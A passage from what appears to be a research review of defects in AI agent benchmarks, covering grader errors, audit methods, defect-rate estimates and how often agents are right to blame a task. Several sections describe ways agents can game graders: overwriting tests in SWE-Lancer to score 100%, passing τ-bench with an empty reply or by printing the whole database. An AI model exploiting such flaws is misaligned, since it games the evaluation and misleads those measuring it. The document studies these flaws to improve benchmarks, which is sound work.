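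Only the eight infrastructure-limited tasks, 6% of the 125, are direct evidence that the environment stopped agents, and even on these tasks up to half of the failures may have had another cause. The 14 tasks with a broken reference solution may also have blocked agents, but in Terminal-Bench 2.0 agents often solved tasks whose reference solution had stopped working. The four tasks with a bypass have lenient tests, which can't explain a failure. The 21 undecided tasks may be sound or impossible.

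Lue Chee Lip and colleagues tested how stable the labels were. Moving the 50% cut-off for infrastructure failures to nearby values changed the labels of one to three tasks. The majority verdict of a panel of AI judges agreed with a human label in 41 of 53 disputed runs. The evidence for the 78 candidates is weaker than these checks suggest, because 53 of them have only one recorded run of the reference solution. Requiring at least two successful runs would leave 25 candidates.

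Pass rates alone could not have separated these tasks from sound, difficult ones, which could easily have the same rates. Among submissions that reviewers rejected from Terminal-Bench 3, agents passed ambiguous ones 17% of the time on average and broken or erratic ones 18% of the time. The average was 10% for submissions with overly strict tests or excessive difficulty, which were grouped in one category. The categories are approximate because a language model assigned the reasons for rejection from the review discussions in a single pass.

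A larger gap is that the screen checks whether the tests accept the author's solution, but not whether they accept other correct solutions, as Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge. Tests that reject correct solutions were the kind of defect that mattered most in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues found three tasks in that version that no agent had solved. In all three, the instructions did not match the tests. None needed a change to its reference solution, so a check of the reference solution would probably have passed them. After the repair, agents solved one of them, sam-cell-seg, in 53.3% of runs. Some of the 78 candidates may have the same defect.

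## Audits of tool-use, web and scientific benchmarks

In the coding benchmarks, most of the defects that made correct work fail were hidden tests that required something the instructions left out. Other benchmarks may grade a customer-service task by comparing the final database with the expected one, a web task by looking for a particular element on a page, and a scientific analysis by comparing one number with the reference result. Audits of graders that compare databases have mostly found that they accept wrong work, which can't excuse an agent's failure. Graders for live-website and scientific tasks commonly reject correct work, as in the coding benchmarks.

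### Two kinds of validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task targets. Impossible tasks and tasks with a shortcut violate this condition. Outcome validity means that an agent gets a passing grade if and only if it completed the task. Tests that are too weak or too strict violate this condition. Violations of either condition can produce undeserved failures or undeserved passes, so knowing which condition a benchmark violates doesn't show whether the defect could excuse an agent's failure.

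Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results. It has 43 items, according to the summary in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. A single flaw is enough for a benchmark to be counted, so these figures don't measure the share of tasks that are defective.

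Zhu and colleagues estimated how six of the flaws they found affected scores, and five inflated them. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing the work. They found a similar problem while revising CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause. The grader checked that the pause command appeared in the database log, but not that the database had executed it, which raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

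### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them through tools, and the grader compares the final database with the expected one. Some requests are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses these, which leaves the database as it was. But an agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database as it was, and it passes.

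According to Zhu and colleagues, such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline set, more than the 35% they cite for an agent built on GPT-4o. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, the grader checks whether the agent's reply contains a passage of database text, so an agent passes if it prints the whole database.

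The 38% is the share of airline tasks on which the grader can't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing. The share of passing runs that should have failed may be much smaller, because an agent that checks the ticket rules and then correctly refuses deserves to pass. The flaw also never makes a correct refusal fail.

In τ-bench, "this can't be done" can be the right answer to a customer, and an agent that gives it passes. The statement is therefore not always a claim that the environment is at fault.

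### Running right and wrong answers through the graders

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders of six benchmarks, including τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by running them on wrong answers. This shows whether a grader is too lenient, which reading its code can only suggest.

One audit covered 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, starting from each task's reference solution, which is a list of actions. Removing one action or slightly changing one value gave a near-miss that should fail. Adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup, gave an equivalent solution that should pass. The audit also tried an empty run for each task.

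The graders of 89 tasks gave the right verdict every time. On 33 others, the grader rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. These graders rejected 53% of near-misses on average, so an agent that skips one required step has roughly an even chance of passing one of these tasks. The remaining 24 are all airline tasks whose correct solution changes nothing in the database, and the empty run got full marks on 23 of them. The flaw that Zhu and colleagues found in τ-bench is therefore still present in its successor.

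No grader rejected an equivalent solution. This is weak evidence that τ²-bench never rejects correct work, because each equivalent solution was the reference solution plus a harmless step. This method would not detect a task where two flights suit a customer equally well but the expected database contains a booking for only one, so an agent that books the other fails.

The counts for all six benchmarks are below. DeepSWE is a set of long programming tasks, and TB-Science is a scientific offshoot of Terminal-Bench.

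| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed defect | Share | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 57 of 146 | 39% | Accepts wrong work |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 | 34% | Accepts incomplete work |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 | 33% | Both, but probably more often accepts wrong work |
| MCP-Atlas | 72 of 500 | 14% | Verdict changes when the same answer is graded again |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 | 9% | Accepts wrong work |
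| TB-Science | 3 of 70 | 4% | Accepts wrong work |

The figures for the last two benchmarks understate the defect rates, because Zhang and colleagues could not test every task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed the tests for 22 tasks, running it produced no verdict for 10, and one environment did not build. Of the 33 remaining tasks, 6 (18%) had a defect. On TB-Science, 3 of the 39 tasks they could test (8%) had a defect.

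Zhang and colleagues attribute the problems with the 33 excluded tasks to their own setup and don't count them as defects, which is reasonable for an audit of graders. But an agent working on the same computers might have met the same obstacles, and it would have been right to blame the environment for some of its failures.

On the two terminal benchmarks, the method could find only one kind of error. It tested graders only with complete, truncated or corrupted versions of the reference solution, so it could not detect graders that reject a different correct approach. Such graders caused most of the unfair failures in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

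### From 723 suspicions to 27 tasks

Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the grading code of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks. The model reported 723 suspected defects. A second model then tried to refute each one, counting any doubt as a refutation, and 158 suspected defects remained.

The researchers could turn 70 of the surviving suspicions into actual answers and run them. The grader made the predicted mistake in 36 cases and did not in 2, and 1 answer failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution did not get full marks on their setup. The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 tasks, or 33%. Including the surviving suspicions that were not confirmed raises the count to 62 tasks, or 76%.

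Most of the initial suspicions were wrong or overstated, but of those that survived the refutation step and that a test could settle, 36 of 38 were right. The second model rejected 565 suspicions, 83% of them because the behaviour was intended or the severity exaggerated, and only 4% because of misread code or invented numbers. An agent that complains about its environment can make the same kind of mistake, by describing something real that isn't a defect.

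Of the 158 surviving suspicions, 110 (70%) concerned graders that were too lenient or left out a required check, and 29 (18%) concerned graders that were too strict. One grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to an answer that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another grader is too strict and gives 0 to standard commands for SLURM, a system that schedules jobs on shared computers.

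Zhang and colleagues did this audit as part of a project on using language models to write graders. Those graders make the opposite mistake, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on the 33 usable Terminal-Bench tasks. Missing verdicts count as rejections, but they explain little of the low acceptance rate because only 7 of the 189 answers lacked a verdict.

An airline task shows how a generated grader can be too strict. A silver member asks for the cheapest round trip and wants to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag under the airline's policy. Claude Code wrote a grader without access to the policy and assumed that the cheapest fare includes no bags, so the grader rejected a correct booking. If developers replace hand-written graders with generated ones, agents that say a grader failed them unfairly will be right more often.

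### A confirmation of something that did not happen

The tools can also be faulty. MedAgentBench gives agents a simulated medical records system. When an agent submits a change to a record, the system replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully". *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that no code in the benchmark makes the change. The maintainers chose this design and documented it, but not in anything the agent reads. The grader treats the reply as evidence that the change happened.

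A careful agent might look the record up again, find the old value, and report that the system is broken. The agent would be right that the change is missing, but that alone would not have made it fail, because the grade doesn't depend on the record. It might still fail if it used its remaining steps trying to repair the record.

Faults like this come from mismatches between parts of a task that may each look correct. *AgentSuite* (2026) presents COBA, an automated audit that uses fixed rules and a language model to compare the user's request, the tools, the expected actions and the scoring rules. Its judgments reportedly match those of expert reviewers closely, and the flawed tasks it finds change the results of model comparisons.

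### When a language model gives the grade

MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use real tool servers to answer questions. The answers are free text, so a language model grades them against a list of facts. The same model grades all 500 tasks, so its weaknesses can affect any of them.

When Zhang and colleagues had the judge grade the same input twice, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable, the verdict changed on 72 tasks. This can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Their other tests of the judge had known right verdicts:

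| Answer given to the judge | Correct verdict | Tasks with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference facts, word for word | Pass | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Pass | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off, within the stated 5% tolerance | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off, outside the tolerance | Fail | 40 |

Here false rejection is at least as serious as false acceptance. Some of it is probably chance, since a judge whose verdicts change between readings would accept some of the rejected paraphrases if it read them again. False rejection is one of the hardest defects for an agent to detect, because its tools worked, its answer was right, and the instruction omitted nothing.

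In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four families of tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas, and disagreed with the grader on 92 of them (18.5%). A disagreement can mean that the grader wrongly failed the agent or wrongly passed it, so the share of tasks on which it wrongly failed the agent is at most 18.5% and may be much lower.

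### Websites that change after the release

WebArena gives agents tasks on websites it hosts itself. For some tasks, the grader only checks whether the agent's reply contains the expected text, so a reply can pass even if it also includes irrelevant or wrong material. For other tasks, a language model judges the reply. Zhu and colleagues found that this judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A". *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that it also treated 45 + 8 as equal to 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these flaws inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

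Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which limits on requests to WebArena's websites also kept agents from completing tasks. An agent can notice this because the site stops responding normally. If the agent had been on course to finish, a complaint about the site would be accurate and would explain the failure, a combination that is rare in the coding audits.

OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, uses live websites for some of its browser tasks. Its graders often find the relevant part of a page by its HTML class or its position in the page's code, so they stopped working when the sites' layouts, addresses and functions changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this task drift had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), causing false rejections.

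They also report that the broken tasks lowered the score of the best open-source agent by 28 percentage points. On 46 tasks, 28 points is about 13 tasks, which is all of the broken ones, so the loss would be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved every one. The figure is better read as an upper limit on the effect of drift.

Whether an agent could notice the drift depends on what changed. If a site's owner renames an HTML class, the page may look normal, and an agent can follow the instruction correctly, report success and still be marked as failing. If the owner removes a function that the task requires, the agent can look for it and report that it is missing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which re-examines 150 public runs, classifies the first case as a grader error and the second as a broken task, and separates both from genuine failures by the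 agent.

### Scientific tasks with an unstated choice

A scientific question can have several defensible answers, depending on how the analyst filters the data or which statistical method they choose. If the instruction leaves the choice open but the grader accepts only one number, sound analyses that reach a different number fail.

Tu and colleagues reported 12 defects in the 102-task ScienceAgentBench to its creators, who confirmed all 12. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before release. Seven of the defects are in the instructions. One instruction gives the wrong input file, another gives the wrong place to save the output, and a third requires something infeasible. Four defects are in the reference solutions, such as a wrong deforestation rate, and one is in a grading script. Nearly all of the defects would cause an agent that follows the instruction to fail.

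The 12% defect rate is a minimum. The creators judged only the defects the auditors chose to report, so the perfect confirmation rate doesn't apply to everything the auditing models flagged.

The evidence from BIXBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics questions, is more independent. Experts re-reviewed 50 of its 205 tasks and revised the question, the answer or both in 17 (34%). Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which were underspecified instructions. For example, one question asks for the correlation between gene length and average expression in protein-coding genes, but the reference solution first removes some genes based on their expression level, a step missing from the question.

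The experts also made mistakes. In one task, they added an instruction to give the answer as a decimal, not a percentage, although the grader already accepted both. In another, the reference solution leaves out two samples without any instruction to do so. The experts missed this, but all five of the auditing models that Tu and colleagues used flagged it.

Together the five models exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues, while the best single model found 13. The models raised 383 flags in total, counting repeats, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' revisions even partly. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies. Adding these to the 111 that matched at least partly gives 135, so about 35% of the flags pointed to a likely defect. Some of the rest were reasonable suggestions for clearer wording, and counting those would raise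 the share.

The 35% is lower than the 41% to 58% that the same method achieved on ScienceAgentBench, but that range covers only flags on tasks with a confirmed defect. The 35% also includes flags on tasks that the experts left alone. It is therefore the closer comparison for an agent that blames the task, since the agent doesn't know in advance whether the task is defective.

Seeing an attempt at the task sometimes helped the auditors. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 exactly identified 7 of the 12 defects from the task files alone, and 10 after it also received the programs that agents had written. On BIXBench, the auditors received only short summaries of the agents' runs, and the results were mixed. Two of the five models found fewer issues with the summaries than without them.

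### CORE-Bench after agents had nearly solved it

In CORE-Bench Hard, agents must reproduce the results of 45 research papers from the code, the data and a README file. Once agents came close to a perfect score, few enough failures remained for researchers to read the records of all of them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used language models to search the runs for signs of a defect, then checked every failure and every flagged run by hand.

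The audit found 15 errors in individual tasks: wrong reference answers, malformed questions, grading mistakes and unsolvable tasks. If each error affects a different task, a third of the benchmark's 45 tasks have one. Another 20 tasks allowed a shortcut, for example because the answer was already in a file that came with the code. The corrected benchmark has 39 tasks, of which 29 are from the original and 10 are new.

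For a second set of tasks, from fields such as physics and engineering, Nadgir and colleagues started with a pool of 30. They removed 12, edited 8 and then added 6 others, which left 24. They ran 12 more agents on these 24 tasks and read the failures, which led them to remove another 5 tasks and regrade one. A quarter of the tasks that had passed the first check therefore still had a problem.

Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failures on the corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard by cause. None of their categories is a benchmark defect:

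| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong metric or computation | 18 |
| Ran out of time on repeated failed fixes | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 7 |
| Could not install the required software | 6 |
| Fell back on images or the web | 5 |
| Ran out of time on a slow process | 3 |
| Rounding | 2 |
| Wrong output format | 1 |

In nine of the 56 cases (16%), an agent could point to something outside its own reasoning. A package would not install in six of them, and a process ran too slowly in the other three. Blaming the task for the installation failures would be wrong, because the benchmark tests whether agents can get old research code to run, and all six failures occurred in one scaffold, OpenCode. The slow processes are less clear, because whether the time limit was too short depends on how long a correct solution takes.

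A defect share of zero on this set can't be assumed for other benchmarks, because Nadgir and colleagues had already removed the defects they could find by reading failed attempts. They expect to find more defects as new agents attempt the tasks.

In a separate test, five agents reported after each run how confident they were that they had succeeded. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the runs passed. Confidence fell as an agent received more error messages from its command line, but the number of messages was unrelated to success. These agents seem to have treated ordinary errors as signs of failure. If agents explain their failures in the same way, they will often name an error that they had already worked around.

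### When every agent fails

Anthropic advises suspecting the task when a strong model fails every attempt. Similarly, Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, recommends checking any task that all agents fail. The benchmark has 41 types of electrical engineering task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit. The agent submits numbers, and a grading program recomputes the physics and checks whether the solution is feasible.

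Each generated test case had to pass three checks before any agent ran. The reference solver had to solve it, the evaluator had to accept that solution, and no slightly altered version of the solution could score higher. These checks missed a bug in one evaluator, which Trashchenkov discovered only after a unanimous failure by the three agents tested.

The three checks test whether the evaluator and the reference solver agree, so a case passes if both contain the same mistake. The agents' solutions were a more independent test because the agents wrote them without access to either program. Engineers did something similar for SWE-Bench Pro when they re-implemented repaired tasks from the instructions alone.

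Unanimous failure was a useful sign of a defect here because the strongest agents solved almost everything else. If three agents each fail 5% of sound tasks, independently of one another, all three will fail the same sound task about once in 8,000 tasks. If each fails half of the sound tasks, all three will fail together on one in eight. Real agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so the true rates are higher, but the difference between the two explains why unanimous failure is weaker evidence of a defect on harder benchmarks. For example, most of the unsolved tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 records had no known defect.

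Trashchenkov's software also retries runs that failed because of lost connections or exhausted quotas, but not runs in which the agent itself failed. It stores the agent's written explanation but doesn't use it in grading. An agent that submits a correct current and explains that the evaluator must be wrong would still fail, but anyone investigating the unanimous failure could read its explanation.

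## Why audited defect rates differ so widely

Audits of agent benchmarks have found defect rates from 4% to 68%. The table compares the main audits. One is from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audited SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks for training agents.

| Benchmark | Audit and date | Tasks examined | How chosen | What counted as a defect | Defect rate | Part that is false rejection |
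|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 | Random sample | One of three annotators reports a serious problem | 68.3% | 61.1%, counting tests only |
| SWE-bench Verified | Brand and Denain, 2025 | 40 | No leading agent solved them | Reviewers call the task invalid | 35% (5–10% of all 500) | Not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 | o3 did not solve them consistently | Engineers find a fault that makes the task extremely hard or impossible | 59.4% (at least 16.4% of all 500) | 54.3% (15% of all 500) |
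| SWE-bench Verified | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 500 | All | A model finds a major fault in the files | 4.2% | Not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu, 2026 | 500 | All | Two models agree that the tests are too strict | 23% | All of it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 | All, through an automated filter | Reviewers call the task broken | 27.4% or 34.1% | About 23% or 25% |
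| SWE-Bench Pro | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 731 | All | A model finds a major fault in the files | 11.6% | Not reported |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu, 2026 | 731 | All | Two models agree that the tests are too strict | 35% | All of it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues, 2026 | 731 | All | The project repaired or removed the task | 66% | 11% to 55% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues, 2026 | 89 | All | Maintainers repaired the task | 31% | Not reported |
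| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 89 | All | A model finds a major fault in the files | 5.6% | Not reported |
| SWE-Gym | *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, 2026 | 2,265 | All usable tasks | The tests reject an alternative fix when an agent runs them | 48% | All of it |
| τ²-bench | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 146 | Airline and banking tasks | The grader gives a wrong verdict on a trial answer | 39% | None found |
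| ScienceAgentBench | Tu and colleagues, 2026 | 102 | All | The benchmark's creators confirm the defect | 12% | Nearly all of it |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Nadgir and colleagues, 2026 | 45 | All | Researchers find an error after reading agents' runs | Up to 33% | Not reported |

### One auditor for 168 benchmarks

Audited defect rates differ partly because some benchmarks have more defects than others. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied one procedure to 168 benchmarks. They took benchmarks reported in at least two of five recent model announcements and added those from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They excluded benchmarks with subjective grading and sampled tasks from the larger collections, for a total of 34,285 tasks.

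Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's files and rated the task's faults from 0 to 2. A task that is clear but hard gets a 0, and so does a vague instruction that any specialist would read the same way. A 1 is a minor fault that some developers would get past, and a 2 is a major fault that expertise can't make up for. The model found a major fault in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

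| Benchmark | Tasks with a major fault | Tasks with only minor faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop computer work) | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| Toolathlon (long tool-use tasks) | 40.7% | 43.5% |
| All 24 coding benchmarks | 14.1% | 14.2% |

The overall rate of 25.7% is a poor guide to coding benchmarks because it includes medical and safety benchmarks, where more than 40% of tasks had major faults. In a few collections the auditor flagged nearly every task, including 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. A single fault in a shared format or grader could cause that many tasks to be flagged.

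Human reviewers then checked samples of the findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% of 56 major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. Because the reviewers started from a written argument that the task was defective, they may have been more likely to agree than if they had examined the task without it.

The review also can't show how many defects the auditor missed. To estimate that, Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's findings with fixes that the Terminal-Bench maintainers had proposed. The auditor, this time using Claude Opus 4.6 and records of agents' runs, identified 14 of 21 defects exactly and 17 at least partly. It missed, for example, the unstated rule in query-optimize that the database file must not change. The result may overstate the share of defects the auditor finds, because the maintainers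 had found many of their defective tasks with an AI-assisted audit, and both lists may omit defects that language models tend to overlook.

The auditor that Wang and colleagues used compares worse on SWE-bench Verified, where it found major faults in only 21 tasks and OpenAI found serious defects in 82. It therefore gave its highest rating to at most about a quarter of the tasks OpenAI identified. Either the auditor missed most of the serious defects, or OpenAI's engineers counted milder defects as serious.

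### Hard tasks and single objections

Reported defect rates differ even for the same benchmark: for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 59.4% and Aggarwal and Hu reported 23%. Most of the gap arises because OpenAI's rate covers only tasks that o3 had trouble solving. The defective tasks OpenAI found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's rate may be higher than that because there are defective tasks outside OpenAI's sample.

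The voting rule had a similarly large effect on the original SWE-bench. The share of tasks with suspect tests was 61.1% when one annotator's flag was enough, and would have been 18.9% if all three had to agree. The rule made little difference on SWE-Gym, where two AI models, each working with its own coding agent, judged whether each task's tests reject correct work. At least one model judged that they do in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and both models agreed on 963 of them (43% of all tasks).

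The type of evidence probably explains the contrast. OpenAI's annotators had to imagine whether some reasonable solution would fail. The SWE-Gym auditors needed an actual alternative fix, and an agent ran the tests on it to see whether it failed. It is easier to agree about a particular program than about all the programs someone might write. Language models may also agree with each other more often than people do because they were trained on similar text.

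### Repairs and blocking defects

The 66% from Dan and colleagues and the 11.6% from Wang and colleagues are defect rates for the same 731 tasks. But Dan and colleagues counted every repair or removal, even a change to grading files alone, while Wang and colleagues counted only major faults.

The same difference in severity appears on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the maintainers repaired 31% of tasks and the auditor found major faults in 5.6%. Including minor faults raises the auditor's rate to 27%, close to the maintainers' figure.

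Two audits can report similar rates and still flag different tasks. Wang and colleagues compared their auditor's findings with the maintainers' proposal, which covered 22 tasks. When given run records, the auditor at least partly identified a defect in 15 of these and flagged 11 tasks outside the proposal. Reviewers checked 11 findings on 7 of those outside tasks and fully confirmed 8, so the maintainers had probably missed some real defects.

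### Reading a task or running it

An auditor who only reads a test can easily miss that it would accept a wrong answer. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write tests, had a language model score existing tests from 0 to 100 and kept tasks whose tests scored at least 80, with people reviewing the results. This removed only 3 of 113 tasks (3%) from DeepSWE, the set of long programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSWE's graders and found that 36 of 106 tasks (34%) accept incomplete work.

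The same threshold removed 270 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (37%), so the model was not lenient on every benchmark. A model may detect a test that demands an odd function name more easily than one that fails to check something.

Running answers through a grader reveals only the errors those answers can trigger, so the τ²-bench audit could have missed false rejections. Running answers also takes more work than reading a task's files. Wang and colleagues put the average cost of their file-reading audit at about $0.60 per task, which made a survey of 34,285 tasks affordable. The engineers who checked flags on SWE-Bench Pro spent about two hours per task.

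### Screening, age and stronger agents

Screening before release lowers the defect rate but leaves many defects behind. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* and Aggarwal and Hu both used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to audit similar bug-fixing tasks. Both models found overly strict tests in 23% of SWE-bench Verified, which had passed OpenAI's strict human screening in 2024, and in 43% of SWE-Gym, which had no comparable human screening. Only the SWE-Gym audit ran alternative fixes and let the models read the reference solution, so the effect of screening could be larger or smaller than this 20-point gap.

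Defect rates also rise as benchmarks age. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 8 of the 28 repaired tasks had no fault except drift. If the other 20 were already defective at release, drift raised the defect rate from about 22% to 31%.

Stronger agents also expose more defects, because an agent has to write a correct solution before an overly strict test can reject it. When Dan and colleagues added evidence from strong agents' failed runs, the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks they flagged rose from 22% to 27%.

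Wang and colleagues measured how run records affected audits of eight benchmarks. With the records, the share of tasks in which their auditor found major faults rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points. When it read only the files, the auditor found about half of the major faults that it found with the records. On most of these benchmarks, the extra major findings were not confined to tasks that the agent had failed, which suggests that the auditor was not simply making excuses for agents that it knew had failed.

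### Errors in the audits

An auditor who has read the reference solution knows which interpretation of a vague instruction is right and may overlook the others. OpenAI's engineers saw the reference solutions for SWE-Bench Pro before they judged the tasks. Wang and colleagues also showed their auditor the reference solutions first, but instructed it to report a gap even if the solution makes the intended interpretation obvious.

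Aggarwal and Hu withheld the reference solution from their judges, who flagged 117 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues flagged 57, counting defects of any severity. The gap is consistent with the idea that judges miss defects when they know the answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the two counts for SWE-Bench Pro were much closer, at 258 and 227.

The reference solution can also mislead an auditor into creating defects. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that this happened with the new *SWE-ABS* tests in 53 tasks.

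Auditors whose job is to look for faults may report too many. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, a second model rejected 565 of the 723 possible faults the first model reported. The SWE-Gym audit may have had a similar problem. Its developers tried to repair defective tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instruction, and accepted a repair only if it didn't reveal the solution and the task passed the audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. Many of the repairs may have been poor, but the auditor may also have been too strict.

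High agreement between auditors doesn't rule out these errors because, as Buchanan and colleagues note, agreement measures consistency, not correctness. In their tests, Claude Code and Codex agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 when they classified each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task by its main type of defect, or as having none. Three cheaper models that only had to decide whether a task was defective reached 0.55 to 0.77. OpenAI's human annotators reached 0.41 on a similar scale when they judged the tests in SWE-bench. Despite the higher agreement between AI auditors, the maintainers repaired only 57% of the tasks that the AI-assisted audit flagged.

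The true defect rate is the share of tasks an auditor flags, times the auditor's precision, divided by its recall. Wang and colleagues flagged 11.6% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks for major faults. At their 73% precision and 67% recall, false alarms and missed defects nearly cancel out, and the estimate is 12.7%. If recall were only 26%, as the comparison with OpenAI's 82 tasks suggests, the estimate would be 33%. Neither recall figure comes from SWE-Bench Pro, so the calculation mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the defects an auditor misses.

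### The auditors' interests

Many auditors have a stake in the result. OpenAI, for example, sells models that these benchmarks rank, and a high defect rate makes the models' remaining failures look less serious. But its audits also worked against it. OpenAI reported that its own models had memorized some SWE-bench Verified answers, which casts doubt on their scores, and it later had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

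Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro and helped audit it. A benchmark's owner has a reason to play down its defects, but once a repaired version is ready, a long list of repairs helps promote it. The 66% figure may partly reflect this incentive to list many repairs, or simply careful record-keeping. Buchanan also co-wrote the original Terminal-Bench paper. Wang and colleagues released their auditor for others to use, and a high defect count makes the tool look more useful.

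None of this shows that an interest changed a particular figure. Admissions that go against a party's own interest deserve more weight. For example, ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed all 12 defects that Tu and colleagues reported to them. Outsiders can also recheck public benchmarks, but this will be harder with the privately written evaluations that OpenAI plans to keep investing in.

### A range for screened coding benchmarks

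In a coding benchmark that people screened before release and nobody has repaired since, probably 15% to 25% of tasks have a defect that makes some correct solutions fail.

The low end is 15%, from the 75 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests OpenAI found too strict or too broad. This figure assumes that every task outside the audit is sound. Several results lie near the high end. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, and correcting for their judges' measured error rates barely changes that figure. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's two reviews give about 23% and 25%, excluding tasks it labelled mainly as having low-coverage tests. The repairs by Dan and colleagues give 25% for the same benchmark, excluding tasks where only grading files changed. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 22% of tasks had a mismatch or an environment fault, though a few of these tasks had tests that were too lenient rather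 than too strict.

The low end is better supported than the high end. At least six engineers reviewed each task behind it, a second team checked their flags, and Aggarwal and Hu's regrading supports the view that strict tests in this benchmark reject many correct fixes. The high end could be too low. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro, although nobody has measured how often their judges flag sound tasks there. The grading-file repairs may also have allowed wrongly rejected solutions to pass in many more tasks.

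The range also depends on whether audits count defects that block only some correct solutions. For defects that leave almost no fair way to pass, Wang and colleagues found rates of 4% and 12%, while the stricter counts by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu were about 16%. All of these figures come from three public benchmarks, and OpenAI and Anthropic models did much of the auditing.

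## What has been measured about agents' own claims

If 15% to 25% of a benchmark's tasks can reject correct work, an agent that blames the task for a failure will sometimes be right. An audit of tasks can't show how often, because that also depends on when agents make such claims. Measuring it directly would require collecting these claims from ordinary benchmark runs and checking each one against the hidden tests and the record of the run. Six studies from 2026 are relevant, but none reports precision, the share of claims that are correct, for defects known to have arisen naturally. One cites a precision figure without stating where the defects came from. The others measure parts of the problem, often with defects that researchers planted.

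### A precision of 99.4%

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Gomez in which eight models worked on coding tasks. Some agents had a tool for reporting problems with the task, some had a written policy against gaming the tests, and some had both. When agents reported a defect, their diagnosis was accurate 99.4% of the time. Matter does not say who judged the diagnoses or whether the defects were planted.

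How often an agent is right to blame the task depends on how common defects are in the tasks used to test it. If every task in the experiment had a defect, an agent that blamed the task after every failure would always be right that it was defective, and could be wrong only about which defect the task had. On a benchmark where defects cause a fifth of failures, the same agent would be right about the cause one time in five.

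The experiment also suggests that agents leave many defects unreported, although almost all the reports they made were accurate. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning alone detected 38.2% of the task defects, and adding the reporting tool raised this to 48.3%.

### Tasks with a missing tool

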